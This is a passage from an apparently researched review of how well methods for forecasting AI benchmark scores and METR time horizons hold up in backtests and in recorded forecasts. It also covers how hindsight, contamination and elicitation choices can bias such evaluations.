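| Chat rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method forecast from release date, with the principal component as an intermediate step. It had less than half the error of the worst method, which forecast from compute with the chat rating as the intermediate step. Adding the principal component reduced error whether forecasts started from release date or compute, but adding the chat rating helped only when they started from release date.

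The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the compute tests define a frontier model as one that no model trained with less compute outscored, rather than one that no earlier model outscored. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore come from which models each includes. There are also few frontier models, so chance could explain the 1.3-percentage-point gap between the two best methods.

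The chat ratings probably also contain information from after the cut. The paper describes recalculating the principal component at each cut, but not the ratings, and its data list a single rating for each model, on a scale that includes models released as late as September 2024. The effect may be small, since most of the votes that determine the rating gap between two old models could predate the cut. Still, the rating-based results are not from a strict backtest, and the team later used one of the rating-based methods to forecast agent performance in 2026.

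The time covered is also short. Nearly all 38 models came out within a year and a half, and some held-out groups span only two months. Pimpale and colleagues warn that this gives little evidence about longer forecasts. They also had to leave out 13 models, including all those from the French company Mistral, because the amount of training data was unknown.

### A rise from near zero in the data

Scores on the hardest level of MATH, one of the six benchmarks, rose sharply in 2024. The 21 models released before mid-April scored 7% or less. Llama 3 70B then scored 25%, and Qwen2 72B scored 38% in June. The second cut in the backtest falls just before this rise, so the method had to predict it from models with very low scores. A forecaster who expected the best score to stay at 7% would have been 18 percentage points too low for Llama 3 70B.

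This is close to the test a safety forecaster needs, although 7% is already above the floor. The headline errors are averaged over all six benchmarks, so they don't show which methods predicted the rise. GPQA scores, which ranged from 23% to 38%, were also near the floor of 25% expected from guessing. They never rose far, so a forecast of little change would have done well.

Some of the low MATH scores probably do not reflect low ability. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest chat rating in the data but scored only 1%, while its predecessor scored 38%. Most likely, the automatic grader could not parse its answers. An earlier model, Qwen1.5 110B, scored zero despite doing well on the other benchmarks. The team evaluated their forecasts only on frontier models, but they used all the models below the cut to fit the sigmoid from capability to benchmark score, so a false zero among them could pull the forecast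 down. An analyst should read some of a model's answers before treating a zero as evidence about its ability.

### Whether the ceiling at a given compute moves

Zhang and colleagues use the same six benchmarks in their backtest, but they estimate a score ceiling for each amount of pretraining compute, which 98% of models should stay below after fine-tuning and other further training. They check each period's ceilings against the next period's models. The first period runs to June 2024, and the other three last three months each.

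The share of later models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the 98% target on four of the benchmarks: GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of reasoning about long stories). The target leaves only 2% of models above the ceiling, so an error of two points could mean that no models exceed it or that 4% do, which is twice the intended share.

The ceiling fitted to the first period was less reliable for MATH and, to a lesser extent, for IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. More models than intended exceeded it on both benchmarks. If the benchmarks had measured a dangerous ability, developers would have underestimated what the next models could do with the same compute.

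The team tested about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best scores generally stayed below the old ceilings. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the ceiling rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute.

A separate analysis used model size instead of compute. It estimated that, from the start of the data to the end, the ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The ceilings could have risen this much even if performance at low compute improved little, because developers can train a small model on far more data than before. The team fitted these estimates to all the results and did not test whether anyone could have predicted 94% from the early scores.

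Zhang and colleagues score only models within the compute range that both periods share, so the backtest can't show what happens when a developer uses more compute than anyone has before. People often want forecasts for dangerous tasks in that situation.

The consecutive periods also share many base models, which makes a stable ceiling less surprising. Llama 3 8B, for example, was the base for 167 models in the first period and 113 in the second.

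A 98% ceiling also leaves out the models that matter most for safety. Out of 1,000 models, about 20 should exceed even a perfectly calibrated ceiling. The team chose it over the maximum because a single strange result can determine a maximum. One variant of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48% on MATH, while the next best variant of the same model scored 8%. That score may come from training on the test questions, but a safety team would want to check, because a real advance could look the same at first.

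### Epoch's common scale for models and benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI takes another approach, estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark. It can also track progress over several years, although most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. The group uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date.

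Ho and colleagues' paper includes one retrospective forecast, which extends the trend in the best models' capability from the start of September 2024 and compares it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. They deliberately chose a start date that was close to the worst case. If they estimated the capability scores from all the data together, as in their main analysis, later results also influenced the earlier models' scores.

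A small error on this scale can have a large effect on what a model can do. The paper relates capability to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person:

task length = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

If a forecast is too low by 0.1 units, the model can handle tasks about 45% longer than predicted. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.1 units is roughly two months of progress.

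The backtest covers only the capability score. To forecast success on a task, a forecaster also needs the task's difficulty and slope, which are hard to estimate when nearly every model scores zero. Ho and colleagues say they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who used those estimates would predict success later than it happens, even with a perfect forecast of capability.

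The paper's other checks split the data at random, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for stronger models. One tests how well the formula fits randomly omitted scores, and another predicts task length for a random 40% of models. The single capability number also doesn't capture how models specialise. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software tasks, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of recognising places from images.

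### Distance, time and the floor

The four studies test different parts of a forecast, as the table shows.

| Study | What the method knows about held-out models | Furthest forecast | Test near the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Their scores on other benchmarks | 75 times the compute at the cut, or 300 times for arithmetic | Persian questions |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date or compute | Several months | MATH, averaged with five other benchmarks |
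| Zhang and colleagues | Compute | The next three-month period, with no extrapolation in compute | None reported separately |
| Ho and colleagues | Release date | About one year | None, since the forecast is of general capability |

The method in the first row also had the held-out models' other scores, so the long distances there do not show that anyone can forecast a score 75 times beyond the available compute. The release-date tests in the second row are closer to a real forecast, but they cover much less time than a developer might need to prepare safeguards.

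Combining the methods would not fill the gap. An analyst could predict the next model's general capability from the trend across release dates, then convert that prediction into a task score with a sigmoid. The retrospective tests give some idea of the error in the first step. But if every model scores zero on a task, the analyst has no nonzero scores to fit the sigmoid to, and none of these studies tests a way to estimate the curve from other tasks.

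## Forecasts recorded before the models were released

Nobody can adjust a recorded forecast to fit the answer, so recorded forecasts help show whether good backtest results came from hindsight. Two of the teams that backtested on public models also recorded forecasts with the same methods, which allows a direct comparison.

### Curves fixed in May 2024

When Ruan and colleagues first released their paper in May 2024, they published the fitted formula for each task and promised to check the formulas four months later. In September they tested the formulas on 20 newer models from eight families, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which were then among the strongest open models.

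They had fitted the formulas to the same models as in their backtest, 47 for most tasks and 30 for the two arithmetic tasks, where they had set a lower compute limit. The formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on all four main tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtraction and multiplication. On GSM8K, the predictions were reasonable for answers with step-by-step reasoning and somewhat inaccurate for answers without it, but still better than predictions from training compute.

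This is good evidence that the team had not just tuned the curves to the models they knew. But the predictions relied on each new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so nobody could have used the formulas in May to predict how strong Llama 3.1 405B would be.

The arithmetic formulas were also unlikely to fail. They already predict scores of 99.9% on subtraction and 88% on multiplication for a model as capable as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so a stronger model only had to score near 100% to confirm them. The other two tasks were a harder test, because the formulas predict that the same model would score 43% on word unscrambling and 16% on the Persian questions. The September update also covers GPQA and MATH, but those results are a backtest because the team recorded no formulas for those benchmarks in May.

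### Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues' method starts from a release date, so they could forecast the scores of models that did not yet exist. In early 2025 they extended the trend in chat ratings to January 2026, then converted the predicted rating into scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine learning problems). On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1.

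They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecasts assume a simple agent with a few basic tools and at most 50 messages, while the high forecasts assume the best publicly known agent designs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public design.

Around the same time, a newsletter called the AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast these benchmarks and two others, OSWorld (simple computer use) and FrontierMath (extremely hard maths problems). Epoch AI, which reviewed the survey with its organisers, counts 421 respondents. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The review also gives the best results at the end of 2025, so both sets of forecasts can be scored.

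| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues, low / high elicitation | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 54% / 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% / 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 0.73 / none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | none | 40% | 40.7% |

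The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI reasoning model whose results came out while the survey was open. The results are the best public scores, so they can test the high-elicitation forecasts but not the low-elicitation ones.

The high-elicitation forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues missed by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, in opposite directions. Their RMSE was 12 points, compared with 9.5 for the same method in their backtest. A somewhat larger error is unsurprising, since the forecasts were made about a year ahead and some of the backtest's windows covered only two months. As far as two results can show, the backtest gave a fair idea of the error. Predicting no change from the scores at the time of the survey would have given an RMSE of 38 points.

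The RE-Bench forecast was less accurate. The team had warned that it might be too low because METR, which supplied the data, had put little effort into elicitation. The result of 1.13 comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. This makes it an imperfect test, but the gap of 0.40 between forecast and result is large compared with the starting score of about 0.6.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that RE-Bench scores would reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Scores reached 1 about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, which extended more than six years after the central date but only 16 months before it. The team had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through pretraining. They warned that progress might be faster if developers trained models to reason for longer before answering,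 as developers later did.

### Where the survey went wrong

The survey median was only 0.03 too low on RE-Bench, close on FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Trend extrapolation erred in the same direction as the survey on all three benchmarks that both covered. These errors are not independent, because the same few models produced the results.

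Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave. On Cybench, some seem not to have extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, some argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and forecast a score close to 90%. Progress then slowed earlier than they expected, and Epoch AI could not find a clear reason.

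Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for dangerous abilities in several areas during 2025. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and the ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models. Still, the largest error was on weapons, where respondents had underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise.

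### A trend in the length of tasks

The most widely quoted capability forecast uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, however quickly the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR runs each model about six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to the results:

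log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, and α and β are constants for the model. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

This method uses a curve from easier tasks when every score on a hard task is zero. Suppose β is 0.7 and the best model has a time horizon of one hour. The formula gives it a 1.5% chance of success on a 64-hour task, so it would probably fail all of a few dozen attempts. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a model will reach 50% on such tasks after six doublings, or three and a half years.

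The forecast applies to the average over tasks of a given length, and results on single tasks can differ widely. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models could therefore still fail every attempt at a particular dangerous task after the horizon has passed the task's length, or start succeeding well before then.

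### Seven months or four

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It extrapolated that the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, in about 2030.

The horizon has since grown faster than forecast. In a retrospective note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared. Doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4, while sixfold growth implies doubling every three and a half months.

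Other estimates also suggest that growth has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed some flawed ones. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the revised estimates imply tenfold growth per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check automatically.

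METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six models supported that estimate. Both this estimate and the long-run trend were on record in March 2025, and the forecast depended on how much past data it used. The long-run trend was based on more data but turned out to be too slow. Kwa still regards it as one of the paper's main results and thinks the paper estimated it well.

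The difference matters for the 2030 date. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 3.8 doublings, which would last until spring 2027 at the recent pace, and until spring 2028 even if growth slowed to one doubling every seven months.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She describes her next forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

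Opus 4.6 came out the following month. Of the benchmark's 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. In the full post, first published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that the horizon will exceed 100 hours, if anyone can measure it.

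Her revision is also a forecast, so it does not prove the original one wrong, but it does show that a modest adjustment for faster growth helped little. At tenfold growth per year, five hours becomes 50, which is above the level she had given a 20% chance of being exceeded.

The measurements have become imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite has few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In April 2026, before METR had published a result for Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Donahue predicted that its horizon would be about 16 hours. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) based this forecast on a line relating 14 reasoning models' general capability scores to their horizons. METR added the model in May but warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite could therefore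 have reliably shown a large error only if the model's horizon was well below the forecast.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

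### Curves that agree now and diverge later

The trend can be extended with curves other than an exponential, which has a constant doubling time. METR compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. For models released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But it noted that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

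The difference between exponential and logistic growth can be too small to measure at first. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours and has been growing about tenfold a year, but follows a logistic curve that will level off at 100 hours. An exponential curve fitted to the early data would put today's horizon at 13.6 hours. Kwa writes that the error bars on a horizon have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, so a measurement today could not distinguish 12 hours from 13.6. After one year, the exponential curve reaches 136 hours and the logistic curve reaches 58. After two years, they reach 1,360 and 93 hours.

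Time horizons could also start growing faster, and Kwa sees a good argument that they eventually will, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this possibility in its model of when AI will automate coding. One constant in the model controls how quickly the doublings speed up, and there is little data on its value. According to Kwa, changing it can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

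This is the two-curve problem described at the start, with horizons in place of pass rates. Measuring more models has not solved it, because each new measurement is less precise than the last and the candidate curves differ most in the range nobody has measured yet.

### What the time horizon measures

Some critics question whether equal steps in the time horizon represent equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and fitted the curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

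They found that task difficulty hardly rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve most affects models whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era.

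To check the new curve, they left out groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them. The new curve beat the older formula on all 12 measures, including versions of the Brier and log scores. The check supports their estimates of past horizons but does not test a forecast, because they held out tasks rather than stronger models. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

Their result matters for forecasts because METR's tasks went up to only about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship between human time and difficulty for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement in models would produce a tenfold jump in the horizon. Cotra gives a reason to expect something like this: people can usually split a project that takes months into shorter pieces, so a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might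 make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts that splitting projects up will fully work, because doing it well is itself a long task.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Large errors can leave the doubling time nearly unchanged if they affect short and long tasks alike. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

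Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, were more than 100 times as long. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so a forecast can be too low for a benchmark but far too high for the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

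### Forecasts that began near the floor

Most of these forecasts started from scores well above the floor. With the simple agent, the best models available to Pimpale and colleagues solved 34% of SWE-Bench Verified and 20% of Cybench, and scored 0.51 on RE-Bench. In the survey, every benchmark except FrontierMath started at 24.5% or higher. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weak models, but recorded their forecasts when stronger models could already do most of the tasks. METR's trend concerns tasks that models complete half the time. It implies forecasts for longer tasks that models always fail, but METR has not published separate scores for those forecasts.

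Of the forecasts with known results, FrontierMath comes closest to testing whether people can forecast from a score near zero. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, the median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But o3 then scored 24%, and the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Respondents who knew about o3 were forecasting from 24%, so the median's accuracy is weak evidence that people can forecast from 2%.

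A later rise from near zero was just as large. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

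A forecast that the score would stay at its starting value of 2.5% would have missed by 39 percentage points. A forecaster could also have used the rate of improvement on another benchmark. The table applies the growth in the odds of success on each 2025 benchmark to the same starting score. Because it uses the full year's results, it shows how much the choice of benchmark matters, not what anyone predicted.

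| Benchmark that supplies the rate | Growth in the odds during 2025 | Implied Remote Labor Index score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, from 24% | 2.2 times | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, from 55% | 3.5 times | 8% |
| OSWorld | 8.2 times | 17% |
| Cybench | 8.5 times | 18% |
| FrontierMath, from 2% | 34 times | 46% |

The odds on the Remote Labor Index actually grew by a factor of 27. Only FrontierMath measured from 2% gives a forecast close to the result, and the same benchmark measured from 24% gives the worst one. OSWorld would have given less than half the actual score, though it tests computer use and might have seemed a better guide to freelance work than maths problems. A forecast of 17% or 18% would have been far too low for Fable 5.2 but nearly right for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21% in Anthropic's results.

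## How hindsight enters through tasks, metrics and cuts

An analyst who already knew the Remote Labor Index result could have used FrontierMath's growth rate, measured from 2%, to produce a nearly correct forecast. A forecaster in October 2025 had no good reason to prefer that rate to the other four, which all gave less than half the actual score. The analyst's knowledge of the outcome would have influenced the forecast through the choice of benchmark, even though no held-out score was used in the calculation. Analysts make dozens of such choices, mostly in good faith.

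### Tasks that had already emerged

Researchers testing forecasts of emergence naturally look for tasks on which an ability emerged, as Snell and colleagues did, and as Ruan and colleagues did for their four main tasks. Such tests cannot measure how often a forecasting method predicts emergence that does not occur.

Suppose that models from before the cut scored zero on 100 tasks, and that the held-out models later succeeded on 10 of them. A method predicts emergence on 9 of those 10 tasks, but also on 45 of the 90 that stayed at zero. Its success rate is 90% if only the 10 emerged tasks are scored, but across all 100 tasks, only 9 of its 54 predictions of emergence were right.

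The same bias can arise when nobody picks the tasks deliberately. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) notes that large mutual fund groups close funds that perform badly, which makes the record of the remaining funds look better. Similarly, evaluators have little reason to keep running a test that every model fails.

Backtests can also be biased by questions whose deadlines have not passed, because only one answer can be known early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 could include that question only because the answer had turned out to be no. For AI capabilities, the bias is often toward yes. If the question is whether any model will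 solve a task before 2030, only a yes can be known by 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that early answers of this kind made up at least 3.8% of one forecasting dataset and 10% of another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the scoring date.

To avoid choosing tasks by their outcome, the analyst can take the task list from a source that existed at the cut, such as the original version of a benchmark, and keep every task on which the models in the fit set scored at the floor. Some bias may remain, because the old benchmarks that people still run tend to be those on which models made progress.

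Dropping noisy tasks has a similar effect. If an analyst kept only the 18 of 46 tasks that followed a smooth trend in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the forecasting method would seem to work every time. The 46 tasks come from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which found that average error over many tasks was predictable but left forecasting single tasks to future work.

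### Whether smoother metrics remove the jumps

Researchers have long argued about whether sudden emergence is real or a product of the chosen metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers.

Suppose three successively larger models get each token of a ten-token answer right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, independently of the other tokens. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 5 to 3 to 1. But the chance of getting all ten right is the product of the per-token chances, as in PassUntil, so it rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a jump.

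They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. Adding more test problems also made the jump in accuracy less abrupt, because it showed that even the smallest models were above chance.

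"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined performance jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. Two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics accounted for more than 92% of these jumps. One metric requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Part of that share may reflect how widely BIG-Bench uses the two metrics. But on tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed apparent jumps in multiple-choice scores, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

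Snell and colleagues reply that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome that matters is pass or fail. A network attack that goes wrong at the last of ten steps has failed. A smooth metric can show that models are getting closer, but the forecaster still has to convert it into a chance of success. In the ten-token example, an average of 1 wrong token corresponds to a success rate of 35%, and an average of 0.5 wrong tokens corresponds to 60%. A small error in forecasting the smooth metric can therefore produce a large error in the predicted success rate.

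Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. For MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the team also measured the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score. Both improved markedly once loss fell below a threshold.

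The Brier score had also improved somewhat before the threshold, but this isn't necessarily early progress. A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On a four-option question, the version of the score that Du and colleagues used gives an average penalty of 1.5 to a model that is certain of a randomly chosen option, and 0.75 to one that gives every option 25%.

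Berti and colleagues also reject the claim that the jumps disappear, and they still see discontinuities on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from later studies that well-chosen metrics can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it. The 2023 argument therefore explains many jumps, especially on tasks with long exact answers, but does not give forecasters a general way to avoid the floor.

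"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" doesn't show that anyone could have chosen the right metric in advance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo already knew which results had seemed to jump when they looked for smoother metrics, and they did not use weaker models to forecast stronger ones. In a backtest, the analyst should choose the metric using only the fit set, then convert the forecast into a pass rate before scoring it.

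### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 work and later the Pythia tests, returned to the subject with another team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Evaluators usually calculate accuracy on such tests in three steps:

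1. They record the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of all the text it could produce.
2. They divide this by the total probability of the available options.
3. They count the question as correct if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the team measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step, but only 40% did after the second. The third step reduced the correlations further.

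The wrong options cause this loss of predictability. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. A stronger model can also miss a question that a weaker model got right, despite giving the correct option a higher probability. For example, the probability of the correct option might rise from 0.1% to 1% while that of the most likely wrong option rises from 0.08% to 2%.

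These effects don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them can overtake the correct one. The Brier score doesn't solve the problem, since it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper's case for the Brier score, because a curve can look smooth under that score and still be hard to predict from compute.

To forecast accuracy reliably, an analyst would need to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But even when the right option had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone can extrapolate the wrong options' probabilities. With scores this irregular, some benchmarks will follow a smooth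 curve by luck, and an analyst who chooses benchmarks after seeing the fit will tend to choose the lucky ones.

### Cuts, curves and questions chosen afterwards

A small change to the cut can turn a successful forecast into a failed one, as Snell and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA. An analyst who has seen the errors at every cut can usually find a reason to prefer the cut that makes the forecast look best. It is safer to set a rule in advance, such as one cut for every tenfold increase in compute, and report all the results.

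Hindsight can also enter through the choice of curve and the details of the test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares two research projects that shared ten tasks and some training data. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in the other, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. On another test, measuring loss on different text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. Each of these setups is defensible, so an analyst who can choose between them after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that suits the forecast.

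Removing test questions can also make a forecast look accurate. Suppose a method predicts a score of 50% and the held-out model gets 45 out of 100 questions right. The analyst checks the 55 failures, decides that 10 of those questions are flawed and removes them. The score is now 45 out of 90, or 50%, which matches the forecast. The 10 questions may have been flawed, but the analyst did not look for flaws among the 45 successes. Bailey and colleagues describe the same habit in finance, where a researcher adjusts a trading system to remove recommendations that she knows lost money. To prevent this, reviewers can judge every question without knowing which models answered it correctly. The analyst can then report the score with and without the questions the reviewers reject.

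### Predictors that did not exist at the cut

In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer give the original figures, as Paleka and colleagues point out, so a trading strategy backtested on these databases uses information that no investor had at the time.

AI researchers also revise their data. METR, for example, has changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, so a strict backtest needs archived copies of METR's figures, as it does for chat ratings.

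Sometimes the whole benchmark was published after the cut. An analyst can still run old models on it and use their scores as predictors. This is a fair way to test whether two abilities are related, but a forecaster at the cut could not have done it. The benchmark's designers may also have chosen skills that recent models turned out to have, which would make it a better predictor than anything available earlier. A test of what someone could have forecast should use only benchmarks published before the cut.

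### Memorised answers and better tools

Held-out models are usually newer than the tests, so their training data may include the questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews research on how this happens. Developers may train on the test itself or on datasets derived from it. Searching the training data for matching text can miss paraphrased questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that training on test questions explained why one of their five model families behaved differently from the others.

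If a score rises because the model memorised the answers, the backtest penalises a method that correctly predicted no new ability and rewards one that predicted a rise on every task. Developers can check whether test items overlap with the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can write similar new questions after a model's release and see whether it scores lower on them than on the originals.

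Better elicitation can also make a later model seem more capable than it is. The choice of agent alone changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-Bench Verified by 29 percentage points. An analyst who tested an older model with a simple agent and a newer model with the best agent could mistake a gap of that size for progress between models.

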